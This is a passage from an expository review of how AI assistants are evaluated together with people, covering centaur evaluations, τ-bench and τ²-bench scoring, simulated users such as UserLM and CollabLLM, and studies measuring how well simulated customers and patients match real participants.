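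If each vote compares two models, each model appears in about 2,300 comparisons on average. That is enough to estimate a model's share of wins with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, if the votes are independent. Getting this many results from a trial in which people complete whole tasks would cost far more.

Like votes on the Arena leaderboard, these choices record only preferences, and RealHumanEval's acceptance rates show that programmers' preferences do not always match how fast they work. A programmer may accept a suggestion just to read it in the editor and then delete it. To compare the models' benefits, researchers would have to assign people to different models for long enough to compare their finished work. The product also needs users, which a company like Microsoft already has but a university group has to attract.

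| Framework | What a new study can reuse | What each new model still requires |
|---|---|---|
| HALIE | Interfaces, recorded sessions and a scheme for choosing measures | Participants for every task, and any questionnaires or outside judges |
| RealHumanEval | Code editor, 17 tasks, automatic tests and logging | About 30 programmers for 35 minutes each, or more to detect small differences |
| ChatBench | Questions, results from people working alone, conversations and a method for training simulated users | New conversations, or evidence that the simulation works for the new model |
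| CentaurEval | Task templates, browser set-up and hidden tests | Skilled programmers for several hours each, and harder tasks as models improve |
| Copilot Arena | A product that already has users and collects their votes | Enough use of the new model, and a separate study to measure benefits |

### Proposals to score people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) want researchers to make the joint performance of people and AI a regular target for AI development. They call such tests "centaur evaluations". According to Kulveit and colleagues, who make a similar proposal, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest employing crowdworkers, running randomised trials and holding long-running competitions with public leaderboards.

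The idea can be written as a production function, which economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = f(H, A)

In Y = f(H, A), Y is the result when a person with skill H uses AI system A. A benchmark estimates f(0, A), the system's result without a person. The uplift for someone with skill H is f(H, A) − f(H, 0). A developer that tries to improve only f(0, A) may also improve f(H, A), as happened in ChatBench, but may miss changes that would help people more. For instance, a benchmark that rewards confident answers gives a developer little reason to train a model to ask questions or admit uncertainty.

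Haupt and Brynjolfsson are mainly concerned with keeping human labour economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues add that joint tests would encourage developers to build systems that explain themselves, adapt to people's goals and help them learn. Both arguments depend on developers improving whatever a popular test measures. The long history of competition over benchmark scores supports this assumption, but a company could train a system to score well with paid crowdworkers without making it more useful to anyone else.

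### Cost, variation and comparability

Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and they hope to reduce the cost with shared platforms and crowdworkers. They would first use benchmarks to screen basic abilities, then simulated people to help developers refine how a system works with users, and finally real participants to test systems close to release.

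Judging by the existing frameworks, shared software removes only part of the cost. At RealHumanEval's rate, paying 30 more programmers would cost $450, but halving the width of its confidence intervals would take about four times as many participants as the study had. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Arena as a precedent, but people can vote on answers much faster than they can complete a task.

Using participants only for systems close to release is a better answer, because it reduces the number of human studies instead of relying on each one to become cheap. But it depends on the quality of the simulated people, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that current ones probably underrepresent fatigue, emotions, biases and the range of real users. If a good version of a system fails in simulation, the developer will drop it, and no later study with people will correct the mistake.

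Kulveit and colleagues recommend dealing with differences between people by using larger samples, standard procedures and designs in which each person works both with and without AI. CentaurEval shows that the last design can work, since it detected a 12-point difference with only 45 people. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure how skilled participants are at using AI, which would help separate the effect of a better system from that of more experienced users.

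Their suggestion to use many different measures is useful, but it raises the risk of false findings. They list 13, including accuracy, time, learning, mental effort and recovery from mistakes. If a researcher tests 13 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level and the system has no effect, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Researchers can limit this risk by choosing a main measure in advance or by using a stricter threshold.

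Comparability is the hardest of the three problems. A leaderboard might test one assistant in spring and another in autumn, with different people who have had different amounts of practice. RealHumanEval had this problem on a small scale when its GPT-4o group took part later than the others. Organisers could include an older reference assistant in every round, much as the search engine researchers at TREC gave every site a shared system. But each comparison would then contain the noise of four group averages instead of two, so matching the precision of a direct two-group comparison would take four times as many people in total.

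Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that established measures of things like trust and mental effort often need questionnaires or trained observers, which can't keep up with a leaderboard that receives hundreds of entries. Developers would therefore want substitute measures based on logged behaviour, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that good joint benchmarks would give researchers a reason to develop them. This argument is somewhat circular, since a large joint benchmark would need trustworthy substitutes before its scores were meaningful.

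The interface also affects the result. Kulveit and colleagues cite Chen and Chan (2024), who found that feedback from a language model on people's own drafts brought non-experts' writing closer to expert quality, while experts did worse when the model wrote most of the content. A joint score therefore measures a combination of model, interface and way of working, and may change if any of them does. Using the same interface for every model makes the comparison fairer, but may put a model designed for another interface at a disadvantage.

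### Effects that build up with use

Participants in these studies used an assistant for minutes or hours, but some harms may appear only after weeks or months. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day could come to depend on it emotionally, even if each reply would pass a safety test. A person who always asks an assistant for advice could also gradually stop making decisions without it.

Suppose each conversation shifts a user's opinion by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. A study of one session would need an enormous sample to detect this. If the effects added up over 100 conversations, the shift would be 20 points, which a longer study could detect with far fewer participants. But the effects might also fade between conversations or stop growing after the first few, and a single-session study can't show which of these happens.

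Automated tests with long conversations can detect behaviours that may appear only after several messages, such as a chatbot claiming to have human desires, but they can't measure whether the user becomes more dependent, changes their beliefs or loses a skill. Chat logs from a product cover longer periods, but a link between heavy use of a companion chatbot and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot caused the loneliness, because people who are already lonely may use it more.

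Early reactions can also mislead in the other direction. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI teammate less over time because they had overestimated it at first. In HALIE's conversation task, people were about as willing to keep talking to Davinci as to TextDavinci, although they rated TextDavinci higher on most qualities. Lee and colleagues recommend checking whether such preferences last after the novelty fades, which would require keeping the same participants for much longer.

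### Use by companies

Some companies already take part in this kind of research. All three ChatBench researchers worked at Microsoft Research, several RealHumanEval researchers worked at IBM Research, and Upwork staff built UpBench.

Anthropic's Economic Index also measures how people work with the company's models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, recent editions automatically classify 52% of tasks as helping a person do the work instead of replacing them, up from 47% in 2025, and report the length of the longest tasks that people complete successfully with the model. These figures describe real use, but users choose tasks they expect the model to handle, and no comparison group shows what they would have achieved without it.

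This is evidence that companies research joint performance, but not that they use it to choose between checkpoints or approve a release. Companies may also run similar unpublished tests, so the public record can't show how common the practice is.

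## How simulated users work

Simulated users, which Kulveit and colleagues want developers to try before real participants, are older than language models. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) cites versions built from conversation data as early as 1997. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains a widely used design from 2007 that gives a program a goal and a stack of things still to say. For a user looking for a bar that serves beer, the stack has those two requirements at the top, questions about the bar below them, and a goodbye at the bottom. The program takes items from the top at each turn and adds new ones as the conversation develops. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) instead describes a neural network trained to predict the user's next move.

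Researchers trained dialogue systems with simulated users because real conversations cost too much to collect, as *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (2020) explains. Many of these simulated users produced coded moves such as "inform: drinks = beer", whereas a language model can write ordinary sentences.

### τ-bench, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. GPT-4 plays the customer. One run goes as follows:

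1. The harness gives the simulator a hidden instruction with the customer's identity, goal and preferences. The agent never sees it.
2. The simulator writes an opening request.
3. The agent either replies or calls a tool. The simulator sees the replies but not the tool calls.
4. After each reply, the simulator writes the customer's next message, based on the instruction and the conversation so far.
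5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulator writes a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.
6. A program compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

The score is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database matches and r_output is 1 if the agent gave the required facts. Otherwise each is 0.

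This scoring works only if each task has one correct ending, so the instruction specifies the customer's preferences in advance. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

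### An invented exchange

Suppose the hidden instruction describes Tom Reyes, postcode 60614, who wants to return a kettle, get the refund on his credit card and find out how much he will get back. In the expected database, the kettle is marked for return with a refund to his card. The required fact is the refund amount, "31.50".

The simulator opens with "Hi, I'd like to send a kettle back." The agent asks for a name and postcode, as the policy requires, and the simulator supplies them. The agent uses two tool calls to find Tom's account and an order containing a kettle and a toaster. It asks whether the refund should go to his card or to a gift card. The simulator chooses the card and asks how much Tom will get. The agent says the refund will be $31.50 and asks him to confirm, and the simulator writes "yes". The agent then calls the return tool and says the return is arranged, and the simulator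 writes the stop marker.

The agent took seven of its 30 permitted actions and scored 1 × 1 = 1. If it had never stated the amount, it would have scored 1 × 0 = 0, and it would also have scored 0 if it had sent the refund to a gift card. But if it had arranged the return without asking Tom to confirm, it would still have scored 1 despite breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing score doesn't guarantee that the agent followed every rule.

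### Variation from the agent and the simulator

In another run, the simulator's opening message might include the question about the refund, and the agent might no longer take it into account by the end. Yao and colleagues set the simulator's temperature to 1, so its wording varies. They set the agent's to 0, although its output can still vary.

To measure reliability, they estimate the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

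pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, the estimate for three runs is 4/10, or 40%.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs, but its estimated chance of succeeding eight times in a row was just under 25%. If every task had a 61% success rate, that chance would be only about 2%. The estimate is higher because the agent solves some tasks almost every time.

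Results differ between repeated runs because both the agent and the simulator vary. Replaying a stored set of customer messages wouldn't isolate the agent's variation, because the stored replies stop making sense as soon as the agent asks a different question. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail runs, they traced four to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instruction and 36 to the agent.

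### When the customer can also act

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telephone company whose simulated customers also have a simulated phone. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar, turn off airplane mode or reinsert the SIM card.

In a sample task, a customer's phone has airplane mode on and a loose SIM card. The agent has to ask the customer to check the phone. The simulator, which plays the customer, calls a tool to read the phone's state and reports the result. Turning off airplane mode doesn't restore the signal, so the agent has to keep looking. The run passes if the phone has service at the end.

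In Barres and colleagues' benchmark, the agent and the customer each see part of a shared situation and can change it with their own tools. The result determines a single score. The researchers describe this setup as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Each task combines small faults, and each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that fix it and a check that the fix worked. A program generated 2,285 combinations, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

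The researchers also gave the agent all the tools, including those for the phone, and a written summary of the problem, with no customer. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a simulated customer and 18 percentage points more without one. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was 25 points. The gap is an estimate of how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to work through someone else, but some of it may come from the simulator's mistakes.

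Two annotators checked each conversation in a sample for such mistakes. The simulator made at least one in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Its mistakes prevented the agent from completing the task in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 88% and 87%. In the telephone tasks, the simulator made mistakes in 16% of conversations and prevented success in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the phone tools, which leave the simulator less to make up.

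The simulated customer is also unusually well behaved with its tools, because its instructions tell it to use one only when the agent asks and to perform one action at a time. A real customer might restart the phone without being asked, and this benchmark gives little evidence of how an agent would cope. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an agent that has tools, and adds tasks that span several services.

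### Simulated and real partners in Collaborative Gym

Customer-service benchmarks usually make the agent and customer take turns. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets both partners act at any time in a shared workspace, where they can plan a trip, analyse data or write the related-work section of a research paper. Each partner can send several messages in a row or edit the document while the other is working, and the software notifies each partner of changes.

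The framework has a simulated condition and a real one. In the simulated condition, GPT-4o plays the person and receives information about the task that is hidden from the agent, such as preferences. Databases with fixed contents replace live search tools, which makes runs easier to repeat. In the real condition, people use a web application with live tools such as Google Maps. Researchers can improve an agent with simulated partners and then test it with people on the same kinds of task.

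A GPT-4o agent working with a simulated partner and a limit of 30 steps finished 73.5% of travel plans, compared with 87.3% for a GPT-4o agent working alone. The collaborative agent's finished plans scored higher, at 0.67 out of 1 compared with 0.59. These scores exclude unfinished plans, so they may overstate the collaborative agent's advantage if the plans it failed to finish were the harder ones.

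In the real condition, 99 people took part in 150 sessions with the same kind of agent, and every session produced a result. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the participants making sure the work got done. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of travel-planning sessions, 74% of data-analysis sessions and 66% of writing sessions. No group worked without AI, so these figures don't measure uplift.

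### What simulation saves and what it keeps

In 2024, a τ-bench retail conversation cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, or about $70 for one pass over the 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues give a total of about $200, which is closer to the cost of three passes. In 2025, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, τ²-bench cost about $0.09 per task for the agent and $0.06 for the customer, or about $40 for one pass over all 279 tasks.

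People cost far more than simulated users. For a study of a writing assistant in *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid participants $10 per conversation, which took 28 minutes on average. At that rate, hiring people to play the customers in all 279 τ²-bench tasks would cost about $2,800, compared with about $16 for the simulator.

Simulation also removes the wait for participants and the risk of harming them. Anthropic uses simulated users to test its models in long, adversarial conversations, which could distress a real participant.

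A simulated conversation can include many turns and missing information, unlike a benchmark of complete questions. In the invented housing example, model B did better with residents because it asked for facts they had left out. Developers could have discovered this advantage before the trial by using a simulated resident who didn't mention a second income, but only if they had thought to leave that detail out.

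### Four ways to build the user

| Method | Inputs | Training data | Advantages | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | A goal and general instructions | No extra data | Cheap; easy to change | Messages too tidy and cooperative; slips into the assistant's role; rarely ends the conversation |
| Prompt with a persona | The same, plus an invented description of a person | No extra data | Can test chosen kinds of user | Stereotypes; the model's habits remain |
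| Profile from real conversations | The same, plus traits and sample messages taken from chat records | No extra training needed, but requires records of real users | Differences between users come from real people | Covers only people in the records; wrong inferences; profile may reveal how the conversation ended |
| Model trained to predict human turns | A short statement of the goal | Many real conversations | Wording and pacing closer to people's | Needs training; may omit facts or add demands; harder to control |

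A role-play prompt can be very short. One in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tells a model to act as a realistic user, stay in character, keep its replies concise and write a marker when it reaches its goal. But companies train these models to be helpful assistants, so they tend to sound like assistants even when playing users. A grading prompt in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) lists faults to penalise, such as asking "How can I help?", polishing a terse user's messages and merging several requests into one.

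Adding a persona changes how the simulated person behaves. τ²-bench includes a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and worries about losing her photos when someone tells her to restart her phone. Agents tended to solve fewer tasks with her than with a patient 41-year-old office administrator. When the simulated person had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Each task used only one of these settings, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

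RealUserSim, a 2026 method from Zhu and colleagues, bases its personas on records of real users. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a language model reads someone's conversations and extracts demographic details, instructions for behaving like that person and examples of their messages. This profile goes into the simulator's prompt. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) also extracts profiles from conversations, then tries to reconstruct what each user wrote. The developer has to keep the conversation's outcome out of the profile, or the simulator may act out that outcome. *TRACER* (2026), which builds profiles from business data, therefore hides outcomes such as whether a customer gave contact details.

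UserLM changes the model as well as the prompt. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained it on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised each user's general goal, g. The model then learned to predict each user message u from the goal and the earlier messages, where a stands for the assistant's replies:

P(uₜ | g, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

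The simulated-user model also learned to predict when the user would stop. Training the larger version, with eight billion parameters, took 227 hours on four graphics processors. The goal researchers give the model has to be fairly general because the model just repeats a detailed one. Without a goal, researchers can't direct the conversation to the task they want to test.

Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators stay in their role by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant say it didn't know and ask the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for the larger UserLM.

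The choice of simulator also changed the assistant's results. As the assistant, GPT-4o averaged 74.6% on mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM revealed only about 76% of the information in the original task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and sometimes added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for a function. Some failures may therefore have come from these omissions or additions, so a lower score alone isn't evidence of a more realistic user.

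### Training an assistant with a simulated user

Ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards each reply separately, so an assistant may learn to write a full answer immediately even when a question would lead to a better result. CollabLLM instead rewards a reply for how the conversation goes afterwards:

1. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, receives a goal, such as an article that the user would be happy with, and writes a vague request.
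2. The assistant, based on Llama 3.1 8B, writes alternative replies.
3. The simulator and assistant continue the conversation from each reply for up to two more turns. They do this three times per reply.
4. A grader scores each continuation. It rewards success at the task and engagement with the user, which a language model judges, and subtracts a penalty for length.
5. The average of the three scores is the reward for that reply, and the training program updates the assistant accordingly.
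6. The conversation continues from a high-scoring reply, and the process repeats.

Suppose that in one reply the assistant writes a complete essay, and the continuations score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. In another, the assistant asks who the essay is for, and the continuations score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average rewards are 0.4 and 0.7, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask. This comparison needs up to 12 simulated user messages. It would be difficult to run with one person, who would have to return to the same point six times and forget the earlier continuations.

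In simulated document editing, one version of CollabLLM raised its interactivity score from 46 to 92 out of 100, while its similarity to the goal article rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Training had directly rewarded engagement, which helps explain the larger gain. Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who were more satisfied with it than with the original model and spent less time on the task.

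The assistant learns to handle the users that the simulator plays. CollabLLM instructs its simulator to make vague requests at first, mention preferences and occasionally make mistakes. The simulator can also see the finished article, so it can usually answer questions about what the user wants, which a real writer may not have decided yet.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives a reward of 0.7 for asking a question the user can answer, 0.2 for asking one the user can't, and 0.4 for writing a draft immediately. If the simulated user can always answer, training favours asking. But if only 30% of real users can answer, the average reward for asking is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, so the assistant has learned the worse choice for them.

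Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on another set of questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the questions that were already clear, up from 10%. Simulated users who can't answer, or who leave when the assistant asks too much, could train it to ask more selectively.

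## How closely simulated users match real people

Developers may judge how realistic a simulated user is by whether its messages read like a person's, whether an assistant succeeds as often with it as with people, whether it ranks several assistants as people would, or whether training against it makes an assistant more useful to people. A simulator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

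Suppose assistant A succeeds with 60% of people and assistant B with 50%. In tests with one simulator, the rates are 75% and 65%. Both are too high, but A still ranks first, which is enough for a developer choosing between them. With another simulator, the rates are 54% and 56%. Their average matches the average for real people, but the worse assistant ranks first. Both results are possible even if the simulators' messages sound unnatural.

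### Conversation style

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with real people. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific to role-play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and the researchers also paired it with 31 simulated users on the same tasks.

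In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

When simulating users, GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its turns, compared with 29.0% for people. It used a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of turns, while people did so in 15.3%. Simulators also tended to disclose more at once. UserLM, a model trained to predict human messages, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people.

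People were blunter than simulated users when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent opened a booking that didn't match the trip, and the participant repeated "Wrong reservation". In the same situation, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and then told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the pattern. Their statistics on reactions to errors count certain words in all of a user's turns, including those where the agent had made no mistake, so they only roughly measure how people respond to failure.

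To compare simulators, the researchers combined their measurements in a User-Sim Index. For each behaviour, they scored the similarity between the simulator's rate M and the human rate H as

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's 49.0% for politeness and the human 15.3% score about 48, and the rates for short turns score about 7. The researchers averaged these scores within four categories: communication style (D₁), disclosure of information (D₂), clarification (D₃) and reaction to errors (D₄). The index is

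USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + R + C) / 6

where R measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match participants' ratings, and C how closely the agent's success rates match at different levels of task difficulty. Both also run up to 100.

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched real people most closely, with an index of 76.0, the average of six scores. Comparing groups of human participants with each other gave 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted to errors in a fairly similar way to people, but its communication style scored only 45.1. Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7.

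The index is useful for finding where a simulator differs from people, but the total score is harder to interpret. The similarity formula heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviours, so rates of 1% and 3% score 50, while 41% and 43% score 98. The index also compares averages, so a simulator could match the average politeness of real customers by making every simulated customer moderately polite, even though some real customers are curt and others effusive.

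A high index also does not guarantee the most accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 8 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with 12 for DeepSeek. The groups of participants also differed from each other by 8 points, so Claude came about as close as another group of people would.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it used polite words in 28% of turns, down from 44% and closer to the 11% for people. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

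Descriptions of particular people worked better in *SimulatorArena*, where Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with people who used assistants for maths tutoring and writing. In the tutoring task, people wrote about 16 words per message, while a simulator with a standard role-play prompt wrote about 90. Giving the simulator a profile of how a particular person wrote and interacted, plus a target range for message length, reduced its average to about 24 words. The simulators still had trouble reproducing people's habits, such as making grammatical mistakes and avoiding formal mathematical notation.

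### Success rates

In Zhou and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The higher figure comes from the most favourable of 31 simulators, so luck may have raised it somewhat. But the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers than with people. The researchers think the simulators made the agent's job easier by volunteering information and cooperating when it made mistakes. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary those behaviours separately to measure their effects.

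Agents had lower success rates with all four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the detailed instructions for their role. Developers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount, because some simulators overstate an agent's success rate and others understate it.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions even with a single simulator. They first tested a GPT-4o agent on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Some of the 9-point gap may come from the newer model having seen the benchmark in training.

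For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 of the tasks. They grouped tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a customer simulated by GPT-4o, and took three from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of the tasks with the same agent. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people.

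The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants, compared with 50.0% in simulation. The gap was larger on some groups of tasks. On the tasks where the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulation inflates success, because whether simulation overestimates or underestimates success on average depends on the mix of tasks. If half of a test's tasks came from the 0% level and half from the 60% level, simulation would predict 30% success and US participants would produce about 35%. If nine tenths came from the 60% level, simulation would predict 54% and participants would produce about 38%. The full retail benchmark has more tasks that the agent usually solves than tasks it usually fails, so overestimates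 are likely to outweigh underestimates. The two studies also used different agents, and Zhou and colleagues tested many more simulators.

Some of the errors at the extremes probably come from having only five simulated runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level may be easier than they appear. Even a perfect simulator would tend to underestimate success rates on the tasks that looked hardest and overestimate them on those that looked easiest.

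That explanation can't account for differences between groups of participants, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50.0% was almost right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

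The difference in success remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were not significant.

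The researchers tried to represent other countries by giving the simulated customer a local name and city. This reduced the average error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan ones. Asking the simulator to be less polite also improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others. These changes are hard to interpret because rerunning the same simulator five times would also have moved some tasks to a different difficulty level.

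The simulated failures were also a misleading guide to why conversations with people failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those in simulation. Most of the failures with people were caused by the people themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or leaving part of it out. A developer working only from simulated failures might concentrate on the agent's tool calls when customers would benefit more from an agent that notices and resolves misunderstandings.

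### Automatic rewards and participants' judgements

All of these success rates use τ-bench's automatic reward of 1 or 0. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1.

Participants were therefore about as likely to report success when the automatic check recorded a failure as when it recorded a success. Combined with the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that participants would have judged roughly 68% of all conversations successful. The two overall rates are close, but participants and the automatic check disagreed on almost half of the conversations.

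Both the participant's judgment and the automatic check can be wrong. When participants said the agent had failed to complete their task because company policy didn't allow it, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases, presumably because refusing was correct. The automatic check can also reject a good solution, as in Anthropic's flight-booking test, and a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent ordered the wrong size. A company would want to know both that the order was wrong and that the customer was satisfied.

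The language model GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as participants. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the length of the scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the task had succeeded.

The human participants may have been more or less patient than real customers, because they were acting out someone else's request and had no money or luggage at stake. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations, and kept only those in which participants appeared to have followed their instructions and answered the survey carefully. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening may also have removed some of the confusion that real customers would show.

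### Simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users could predict how well people would do with an assistant's medical advice when they had to make the final decision themselves. The trial gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history. Each participant worked on up to two of ten scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of five responses, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

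The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant. The simulated participant received the full scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions.

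| Condition | Named a relevant medical condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Participants without them | Significantly higher than with the models | No significant difference |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using the models, which suggests a rate of around 45% in the control group. The models had enough knowledge to help, but much of it was lost in the conversations. Although a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, participants often left it out of their answers. They also had to pick it out from other suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message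 left out information the model needed.

The simulated patients reproduced part of the drop in performance seen with real participants. When naming conditions, their average result was closer to the participants' than to the models' alone. When choosing a response, they did no worse than the models alone, so the simulation did not predict that real participants would do worse.

Simulated users were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When users simulated by GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on choosing a response in one scenario than in another, real participants scored only about 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the relationship between simulated and real scores was close to zero with all three models. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but their margins of error exclude the one-to-one relationship that an accurate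 simulator would produce.

Simulated patients varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose the wrong one. Running more simulated patients wouldn't have made the results more like people's.

Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict participants' results either. Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical assistants with real users before release. The trial's evidence for this is limited to 2024 models and one simulated patient prompt. Later models may ask better questions, and a simulated patient based on real conversations might predict people's results more accurately, so the gap may have changed.

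### Rankings of assistants

A developer choosing between assistants may not need an accurate success rate if the simulator ranks the assistants correctly. The τ-bench studies can't show whether simulators do this, because each study tested only one agent with human participants. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but had no human results for that agent.

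*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a direct test. A model labels each reaction from a user, and the score for a conversation is

s = accepts + stops − corrections − rejections

The test ranks agents by this score and compares the result with a reference ranking using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four agents form six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the paper's application, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels both the real and the simulated reactions. If it mislabels a certain kind of reaction in both, the rankings may agree more than they should.

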